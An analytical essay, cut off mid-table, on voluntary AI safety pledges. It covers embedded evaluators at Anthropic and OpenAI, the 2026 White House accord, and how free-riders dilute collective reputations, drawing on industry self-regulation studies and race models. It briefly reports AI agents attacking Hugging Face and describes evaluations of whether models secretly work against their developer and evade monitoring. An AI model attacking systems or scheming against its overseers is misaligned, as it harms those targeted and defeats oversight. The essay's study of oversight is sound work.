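Embedded evaluators try to combine a tester's skill with an employee's view of the company. They use internal systems, follow decisions as people make them and publish their own assessments. Letting them in can be a costly signal. If they raise d from 0.1 to 0.4, a free-rider facing a penalty of 500 no longer gains by signing a pledge of strictness 40. A credible developer still nets 60, minus any losses from leaks.

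Interest in embedded evaluators grew after July 2026, when AI agents powered by OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood investigated. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* says a planned two-day visit to OpenAI became six days over three visits, and the researchers received more complete transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings. But they also said their decisions about drafting and redacting the report reflected a concern that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

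Access to more records is of limited use to a team that does not have time to read them. Mother Jones reports that the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than human researchers'.

Amodei made Anthropic's pledge on 12 September, in an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He said embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would match the pledge and give evaluators "employee-like access". Within days, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

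Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. One of the two people said that the parties had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not apply to all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text.

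### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promised the evaluators access comparable to an employee's and said they could verify whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. The companies were still settling many of the details.

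METR received much clearer terms on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague. The team may not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

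Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the METR team's work. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors, though it says it generally tries to share such information when the need is great enough.

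METR is the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic is also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

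### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models and their risks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the organisations would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

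Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI has the most detailed public terms. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. They will assess specific claims, for example that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. They can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though they can suggest others. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unflattering.

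The rule on publishing what employees say may matter more than the time limit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee tells Apollo about an undocumented breach, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by refusing to confirm them. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

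METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It will set its own priorities within that run, and it also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

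| Arrangement | Access to staff | Access to code and systems | Internal messages | Control over publication | Payment | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and METR | Staff may share as with a colleague | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors; no model architecture | Unclear | METR decides; narrow redactions | None; METR uses its own funds | Unclear |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Direct conversations promised | Comparable to an employee's, with details unsettled | Unclear | Anthropic can approve new evaluators' reports | Anthropic pays | Five-year investment plan |
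| Anthropic and SecureBio | Unclear | Narrow investigations | Unclear | Anthropic must approve | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Approved staff only | Relevant code, data and training results | No Slack | Apollo writes; redactions and the rule on staff conversations apply | Unclear | Four months |
| OpenAI and METR | Unclear | Models and records from one training run | No Slack | METR publishes after redactions | None | Unclear |
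| OpenAI and Transluce | Approved researchers only | Approved models and safety documents | No Slack | Transluce publishes after redactions | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | "Deep access" to models and systems | No Slack | Goodfire publishes some findings | Unclear | Unclear |

### Measured against the evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter calls for independent evaluators, a range of organisations and expertise, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and the same access as highly privileged employees. More than 100 people initially signed it, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories work for evaluators, which would benefit from wider access, but the conditions are still a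 useful standard.

Anthropic's agreement with METR nearly meets the condition on access, but Anthropic withholds its models' architecture, and the letter allows exceptions only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. OpenAI is much further from meeting the condition, because an employee responsible for assessing risk would not normally need approval to talk to each colleague or have to work without Slack, the company's internal messaging system.

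OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that evaluators reach their own conclusions, and the letter allows redactions to protect intellectual property and security. The restriction on Apollo publishing information from staff is harder to reconcile with the letter, because it covers anything OpenAI declines to confirm, not just trade secrets. Anthropic can also veto SecureBio's reports, which violates the condition that evaluators have full editorial control.

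Four organisations are studying OpenAI's systems from different angles, while only METR has comparable access at Anthropic. However, all four are working on alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and related safeguards, whereas Anthropic has brought in a specialist in biological risks besides METR. OpenAI's description of the four organisations' tasks does not include checking whether it follows its own safety framework.

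METR's funding gives it some protection from retaliation by either company. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers have supplied access and computing credits. METR would lose no fee by publishing an unwelcome finding, but it could lose access to the next model. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

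### Criticism of OpenAI, and its reply

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, explains that a company's staff help outside researchers find their own blind spots. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without prior approval. An employee who wants to report misconduct in confidence might therefore not contact them at all.

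Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". Being fired may have given them a grievance, but the published restrictions support their criticism.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen the relationships and help establish good practices. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally.

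The lack of a standard explains why companies might disagree over details such as redactions, but not why OpenAI offered less than the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Altman, had promised. That phrase has a fairly plain meaning, and Anthropic had given METR something close to it a month earlier. By early December, OpenAI had delivered only part of what Altman promised, though it may still deliver the rest, since it calls these agreements a first phase and he set no deadline.

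Mowshowitz similarly approves of all four choices and credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily, but he notes that it cited the White House accord as its commitment and left out Altman's stronger pledge. A company that measures itself only against the weaker of two promises can truthfully claim success even if it has broken the stronger one.

### Doubts about Anthropic's evaluators

Accenture is also a commercial partner of Anthropic. TechInformed reports that the two were setting up a business group to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Anthropic says they would also invest together in a centre to design new AI products for Accenture's clients. The Evaluator Forum's letter, published the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. Accenture would have a reason to soften a report that might damage a product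 it helps to sell.

Anthropic defended paying Accenture directly by citing the urgency of the work, but said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, as AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. The arrangement is not exclusive, and Accenture will also evaluate other developers. These points address the fee and reliance on one evaluator, but not the rest of the business relationship, so Accenture's favourable findings should carry less weight than METR's.

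David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubts that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work at Anthropic or invest in it. By its own account, METR accepts no funding from AI companies or the executives who run them. It has also published a judgement that an Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion, which is some evidence that these ties do not stop METR from criticising the company.

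Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that bank examiners work in whole teams and have decades of established practice to draw on. Six people may catch a breach in the area they study and miss one elsewhere, so a clean report on one model is weak evidence about the rest of the company.

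### The other developers

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have supported the idea of outside evaluators, but neither they nor Meta appear to have announced arrangements as extensive as Anthropic's with METR. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already proposed in July that developers let a standards body review models for up to 30 days before release. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* says this would be voluntary at first and might later become mandatory. Such a review could reveal a dangerous model, but the reviewers would not monitor what happened inside the company during training.

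Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed Amodei's proposals, and xAI has given METR access for some of its risk assessments. Google, Meta and xAI have also signed the White House accord, but a company could satisfy its wording with an auditor who visits once a year to check paperwork, so outsiders cannot judge from the signatures how likely anyone is to detect a broken pledge.

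## How free-riders and opt-outs dilute a shared pledge

One signatory of the White House accord could hire a demanding auditor and another a friendly one, and the published list of signatories would not show the difference. Outsiders can see that a company has signed more easily than they can see its conduct, so they judge it partly by the signatories' collective reputation.

Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) models a group's reputation as the aggregate of its members' reputations. The group's reputation matters only when outsiders have some, but not complete, information about individual members. If customers knew exactly how each AI developer tested its models, they would have no reason to care whether it had signed a pledge. But a developer would lose nothing by breaking the pledge if customers could never learn anything about that developer in particular.

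In a 1993 working paper, an earlier version of the article, Tirole explains how a bad collective reputation can outlast the people who earned it. In the model, a single burst of corruption leaves many people with tainted records and little reason to reform. Newcomers can't prove that they arrived later, so others suspect them too, and they gain too little from honesty to make it worthwhile. A brief crackdown doesn't undo the damage. If a safety pledge were discredited in this way, a developer that later joined and kept it might wait years for any credit.

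Suppose outsiders see only who has signed a pledge, and the benefit of signing is 100 multiplied by the share of signatories that are credible. Keeping a pledge of strictness 35 reduces a credible developer's payoff by 70, at 2 per unit of strictness as before. Free-riders sign, do nothing and face no penalty. If only three credible developers sign, each gains 30 overall. If two free-riders then join, the credible share falls to three in five, which dilutes the benefit of signing from 100 to 60. Each credible developer now loses 10 overall, so it leaves.

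The free-riders add nothing to the total value of the name, which is 300 whether three developers share it or five, so the 120 they receive comes from the developers that earned it. Once all the credible developers have left, the name is worth nothing to the free-riders either, but each of them still has a reason to join before that happens.

A pledge of strictness 20 costs a credible developer only 40, so it stays until the credible share falls below 0.4. The table shows how many free-riders different pledges can survive if three credible developers sign. (As before, a credible developer that only breaks even stays.)

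| Strictness (s) | Cost to a credible developer | Lowest credible share at which it stays | Free-riders that three credible developers can tolerate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 12 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 35 | 70 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 45 | 90 | 0.9 | 0 |

Stricter pledges are easier to dilute. Strictness can keep out free-riders that expect to be held to their promises, but if free-riders can sign and do nothing, it burdens only the developers that keep their word.

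Only some ways of opting out dilute the shared name. A signatory dilutes it by using an escape clause or quietly doing less than it promised, but a developer that never joins can't, because it doesn't use the name. The effect of an open withdrawal depends on which member leaves. In the group of five, the name's value would rise from 60 to 75 if one free-rider left, and fall to 50 if one credible developer left. The two remaining credible developers would then lose 20 each, making another departure more likely.

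### Why ordinary members cut corners

A shared name can lose value even if no especially bad member joins. Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, model a group of identical firms that sell food under a regional name, such as Washington apples. Buyers can't trace an apple to its grower, and they learn about the group's average quality only after a delay. A grower that improves its fruit pays the whole cost of doing so but shares the benefit with every other grower. In the long run, the firms settle where

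p′(R) = (1 + rN/k) · c′(q).

Here p′(R) is how much the price rises with a small gain in the group's reputation, and c′(q) is what a small gain in quality costs a firm. N is the number of firms, r is the rate at which they discount future profits, and k is how quickly buyers learn. If r is 0.05 and k is 0.5, a single firm stops improving when a further gain would be worth 1.1 times its cost, whereas ten firms stop when it would be worth twice its cost. If buyers learned four times as fast, ten firms would stop at 1.25 times the cost. Faster news about the group's average conduct therefore leads firms to improve quality further, even if it doesn't identify the worst members.

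When five developers share a pledge, each one's conduct changes the credible share by a fifth, which is worth 20 to that developer. If keeping the pledge costs 40 and nobody can trace a breach, a developer that cares only about its own profit will break it. With only two developers, keeping the pledge would be worth 50 to each, so the same developer would keep it.

Winfree and McCluskey suggest that enforceable minimum standards could help. Firms could also agree that if the group's reputation falls, they will all lower their quality for a while, which gives each firm a reason not to cheat. The clauses that let an AI developer weaken its safeguards when a rival does resemble this threat. But AI developers who carried it out would expose the public to more danger, a more serious harm than lower-quality apples.

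Washington's growers also had a measurement problem. The grading system rewarded colour, shape and size but largely ignored taste, so a grower could get a good grade for apples that people didn't enjoy eating. Winfree and McCluskey connect this to the industry's difficulties since the mid-1990s, though they offer it as a case that fits their model and don't test the model against it.

Unlike apple growers, AI developers sell products, such as ChatGPT, that customers can trace to a particular company, so customers can judge how each company's products behave without relying on a shared name. They rely on the shared name more for conduct they can't see, such as how well a company protects its model weights from theft.

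### When nobody is sure what a signature means

In the examples so far, observers know how strict the pledge is. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) studies ecolabels, whose standards shoppers often don't know. A shopper who sees a label has to judge both how good the product is and how easy the label is to get. If the product has a bad reputation, the shopper will suspect that the label is easy to get. The paper calls this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to belong to a club that would accept him.

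Suppose observers think a pledge is equally likely to be strict enough that only credible developers can meet it or lax enough that any developer can, and every developer that can meet it signs. If observers gave a developer a 50% chance of being credible, signing raises that to 67%. A developer they gave only a 10% chance gains much less, rising to just 18%, because they mostly conclude that the pledge is lax. If observers knew the pledge was strict, signing would convince them that either developer was credible.

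A weak signatory can also make a pledge less credible for the others. If a known free-rider signs, observers infer that the pledge is lax. Their estimate for the developer they had raised to 67% then falls back to 50%, though its conduct hasn't changed. Harbaugh and colleagues conclude that disreputable firms have a reason to adopt the same labels as respected firms, and that respected firms have a reason to avoid labels that disreputable ones use.

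Having several labels makes the dilution worse. When shoppers can't tell the easy standards from the hard ones, they can conclude from a label only that the firm has met the easiest standard. In the model, labels become almost uninformative as their number grows. AI companies made commitments at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, then signed the White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles in 2026, and few customers could rank these by strictness.

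The comparison with ecolabels has limits. A product must be certified before it can carry an ecolabel, whereas an AI company can sign a pledge without passing any test. But AI pledges are short public documents that anyone can read. *But What Does it Mean?* (Heyes, Kapur and colleagues, 2018) models buyers who can put effort into learning what labels mean. A government department or a bank that spends millions on AI has good reason to make that effort, but someone choosing a chatbot does not. Even careful reading won't reveal how strictly each company's auditor applies the pledge's wording.

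### Responsible Care, a pledge without penalties

Dilution is harder to prove than poor compliance because evidence of a broken promise is not enough. A researcher must also show that outsiders could not tell careful members from careless ones and therefore trusted the pledge less, or that careful members left or reduced their efforts.

The best-studied example comes from the chemical industry. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members when the public considers their industry untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. American chemical companies were in that position after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers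 Association started Responsible Care, a programme with ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it.

The programme required members to have plans for reducing pollution but didn't say by how much. Members assessed their own progress each year. By 2000, when King and Lenox published their study of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

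King and Lenox used the emissions reports that federal law requires from factories. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including 130 Responsible Care members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were large, well-known firms and those that mainly made chemicals.

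Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they urge caution about claiming that the programme did harm. They are more confident that it didn't speed up its members' progress. Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

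Responsible Care therefore had many poor performers, and outsiders could not easily identify them from the membership list. But King and Lenox didn't measure whether the public came to trust the name less. They also found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990, or that clean ones left to avoid association with them.

Responsible Care's stable membership doesn't rule out dilution, because clean firms had other reasons to stay. Leaving the program meant leaving the industry's main lobbying group. A company as closely identified with chemicals as DuPont might also do more than its share, since it would suffer more than most if the industry's reputation collapsed. In the numerical model, a credible developer that loses 10 by keeping a diluted pledge will still stay if membership is worth 15 to it for other reasons.

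By 2002 the industry had responded to the criticism by replacing the old codes with a new management system and introducing a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to its reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to obtain outside certification. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal government report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

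Later studies were less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on members' emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Certification may have helped somewhat, but it evidently didn't produce a large improvement. One possible reason is that an inspector can confirm that a company has a management system without requiring it to pollute less. A board committee that reviews an AI company's controls could have the same weakness.

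### Sanctions, and members that join late

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes adverse selection, in which weak firms join to hide their poor performance, and moral hazard, in which firms make less effort after joining. The two can look alike from outside. An association can address adverse selection by refusing or expelling weak firms, but to address moral hazard it must keep monitoring its remaining members.

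In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared the programmes of four trade associations. They found that explicit sanctions, such as expelling members that don't comply, can help a programme avoid attracting the dirtier firms in its industry. They compared only four programmes, so other differences between the industries could also explain the result.

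The American nuclear industry had much stronger enforcement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful and described the regulator as a "gorilla in the closet". The group's small size also helped, as did regulation that limited competition between its members. AI developers are also a small group, but they compete fiercely, and the White House accord gives no regulator the power to shut down a signatory that fails its audit.

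*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) studied Climate Challenge, a programme in which American electric utilities made voluntary agreements with the Department of Energy to cut greenhouse gas emissions. From 1995 to 2000, participants as a group did not cut emissions significantly more than other utilities. But early joiners tended to make a real effort, while late joiners were more likely to participate only in name. A list of participants would not show this difference, so late joiners could dilute the pledge's credibility. The study measured what the utilities did, though, not what outsiders believed about them.

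These findings apply only imperfectly to AI. A few well-known companies dominate the field and journalists scrutinise each of them, so a weak member is less likely to go unnoticed than one of 160 chemical firms. But King and Lenox had ten years of emissions figures for each factory, thanks to federal law, and no comparable public record exists of how well AI developers test or secure their models. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

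### How the 2023 signatories scored

Wang and colleagues provide the closest equivalent for AI. They scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments, giving points for documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The table groups the rounded scores by signing date, and the last column shows the average score of all companies that had signed by that date.

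| Signed | Scores (%) | Average of new signatories | Average of all signatories to date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Adobe 50, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 | 45% | 56% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13% | 53% |

(Wang and colleagues list Adobe at 37%, but the averages they report imply 50%.)

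As in the utilities' programme, the companies that joined first did better. Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies' business practices fitted the commitments better. The first group may also have had a little more time to publish evidence, though the second group had more than 15 months. The best predictor of a company's score was membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the most advanced developers. Its six members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

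The average in the last column falls from 69% to 53% as more companies join, which looks like dilution. A customer who knew only that a company had signed would have had less reason to expect good documentation from it in 2024 than in July 2023. But the commitments were a poor match for some later signatories. Wang and colleagues point out that a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that largely doesn't develop models. This promise may have mattered very little for some of the eleven companies that scored zero on it.

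Some points were also easy to earn. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for watermarking, which helps people identify AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, however, earned the point for sharing private information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

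Like the apple growers' grades, the scores depend on what outsiders can see, so they are only indirect evidence of poor compliance. They are better evidence that outsiders could learn little about a company from its signature, since firms that scored 13% and 83% had made essentially the same promises. Nobody has shown that customers or officials trusted the commitments less as weaker companies joined, or that a careful company left because weaker ones had joined.

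### Seoul, and frameworks that became weaker

The commitments made in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check, because companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's 2025 review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies, out of 20 that had signed by then. The twelve included all the leading American developers. The promise therefore had some effect, especially among the companies that outsiders watched most closely.

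Compliance with other parts of the commitments is harder to judge. xAI met the Paris deadline with only a draft. TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that the company had missed its own deadline for the final version, which it published that August. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing full details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The commitments call for companies to be transparent about how they carry them out, but set no deadline for publishing test results after a release.

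These disputes are mainly about compliance, and they dilute the pledge little because everyone can see which company published a document late. The greater risk is that a company removes the most demanding parts of its framework, because it can still keep its promise to have one.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening earlier commitments to safety measures. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the institute's evaluators called this "moving the goalposts" and gave no company more than a C+ in its AI Safety Index. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise of a unilateral pause fits the accusation.

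The institute grades companies by its own standards, so a C+ doesn't mean that a company broke a promise. Weakening a commitment openly is also different from breaking it in secret, because anyone who reads Anthropic's new policy can see what changed and adjust their opinion of Anthropic alone. Dilution comes from people who don't read the policy and keep treating all frameworks as equivalent. If they learn only that "AI companies" have weakened their frameworks, they may also lose trust in developers that have kept theirs intact.

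### The 2026 accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is more vulnerable to dilution than the 2023 commitments, because it says less about what a signatory must do. An Associated Press report carried by KSL puts its length at 308 words. Its signatories make four promises, which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes:

- to have robust internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking;
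- to give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- to have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and sets no penalty for a breach. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law". Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said the accord lacked the 2023 commitments' specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. When the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor compliance, the White House did not answer directly, according to the report KSL carried.

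The accord's supporters can point out that it has only six signatories, all well known, and that outsiders can easily check whether each has created the promised board committee by January 2027. Outsiders will find it much harder to learn whether the committee challenges the company's managers. Companies may therefore comply well with the accord's wording while outsiders still learn little about safety, much as they would from an ecolabel with an unknown standard.

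Companies outside the accord can also benefit from it. Nash notes that firms share in gains from an association's lobbying even if they never join. If the accord helps persuade Washington not to regulate AI, Microsoft and Amazon will benefit without having signed. This free-riding wouldn't dilute the accord, because nobody would mistake the two companies for members.

Inside the accord, the risk is that signatories will keep the same promise in very different ways. Anthropic has given METR almost as much access as an employee has, along with the freedom to publish, while OpenAI has kept its own promise of embedded evaluators only in a weaker form. A third signatory might hire only an auditor who comes once a year, which the accord's wording allows. All three could say that they use an independent evaluator. If customers and officials accept that description, Anthropic gets no extra credit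 under the accord for its extra burden.

Anthropic can still earn that credit by publicising its arrangement with METR under its own name, as it has done. This works as long as people look at the details of each company's arrangements. Earning credit separately also gives the most careful signatory less reason to care about the accord's reputation or to press the other five to hire demanding auditors.

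## When restraint loses ground to rivals

When one company opts out of a shared pledge, the others can lose more business by keeping it. Suppose two developers promise to delay any model that fails a safety test. If both delay, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one does, its customers can switch to the rival's newer model. The careful developer can publicise its good conduct, but some customers who know about it will still want the better product.

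In the numerical model, take a pledge of strictness 40, with a 50% chance that events will test it. When the test comes, keeping the pledge costs a credible developer 2 × 40 = 80. Now let each unrestrained rival, meaning one that carries on regardless, add a loss of 40. With n such rivals, the expected cost of signing and keeping the pledge is

0.5 × (80 + 40n) = 40 + 20n.

| Unrestrained rivals (n) | Cost when events test the pledge | Expected cost at signing | What a credible developer nets |
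| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 160 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 240 | 120 | −20 |

A credible developer with four unrestrained rivals declines to pledge. A breach penalty of 500 already deters free-riders from pledging, so nobody pledges, and refusing to pledge is no longer evidence of bad faith. If half of all developers are credible, one that refuses to pledge is certainly a free-rider when it has no unrestrained rivals, but has an even chance of being credible when it has four.

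Unrestrained rivals can also appear after a developer has signed a pledge. At a penalty of 500, a developer that breaks its pledge loses 200 on average. A credible developer that expected no such rivals but later faces four would lose 240 by keeping its pledge, so it will break the pledge.

A developer can respond to competition by promising less. Suppose a less strict pledge proportionally reduces the loss to each rival. Against four rivals, a pledge of strictness 30 has an expected cost of 0.5 × (60 + 4 × 30) = 90. A credible developer then nets 10, while a free-rider still gains nothing by signing. The pledge therefore still separates credible developers from free-riders, but it may require less caution than the public needs.

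### Why races erode caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. More teams and greater hostility between them can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger grows when teams know more about one another's abilities, because they can see how much caution they must drop to win. Pledges need some openness to be credible, but a developer can reveal how it tests its models without revealing how powerful the next one will be.

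Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019) describe the race as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Every developer would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it would gain by defecting. Cooperation is more likely when developers trust each other and when a careful developer has low exposure, meaning it loses little if another defects. In the numerical model, trust lowers the number of unrestrained rivals a developer expects, and lower exposure reduces the loss of 40.

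In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) uses this account to explain why a 2023 open letter failed. The letter, from the Future of Life Institute, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead attributes this to developers not being confident that the others would follow.

### Promises that rivals can enforce

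*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether developers could escape the race by making binding promises to each other. In its model, two developers need about 100 steps to reach a large prize, and each works either safely or unsafely throughout. Safe work costs a little more and takes longer; in the main example, an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast. The first to finish takes the prize, or they split it if they finish together. But an unsafe winner risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

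The table shows roughly what each developer earns per step if an unsafe winner has a 50% chance of disaster. Earnings are scaled so that half the prize, earned at the safe speed, equals 1.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer works safely | 1 | 0 |
| Developer works unsafely | 1.5 | 0.75 |

An unsafe developer facing a safe one works 1.5 times as fast and wins the whole prize, worth 2, but keeps it only half the time, so its expected payoff is 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. Each developer does better by working unsafely, whatever the other does. Yet each would earn more if both worked safely (1) than if neither did (0.75).

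Developers' individual incentives conflict with the group's interest when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers tend to settle on safe work without enforcement. Below 33%, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so Han and colleagues treat risk-taking as the better outcome for the group.

They then let developers commit to safety before the race. A commitment takes effect only if both developers agree to it. There are five strategies:

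| Strategy | Commits? | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
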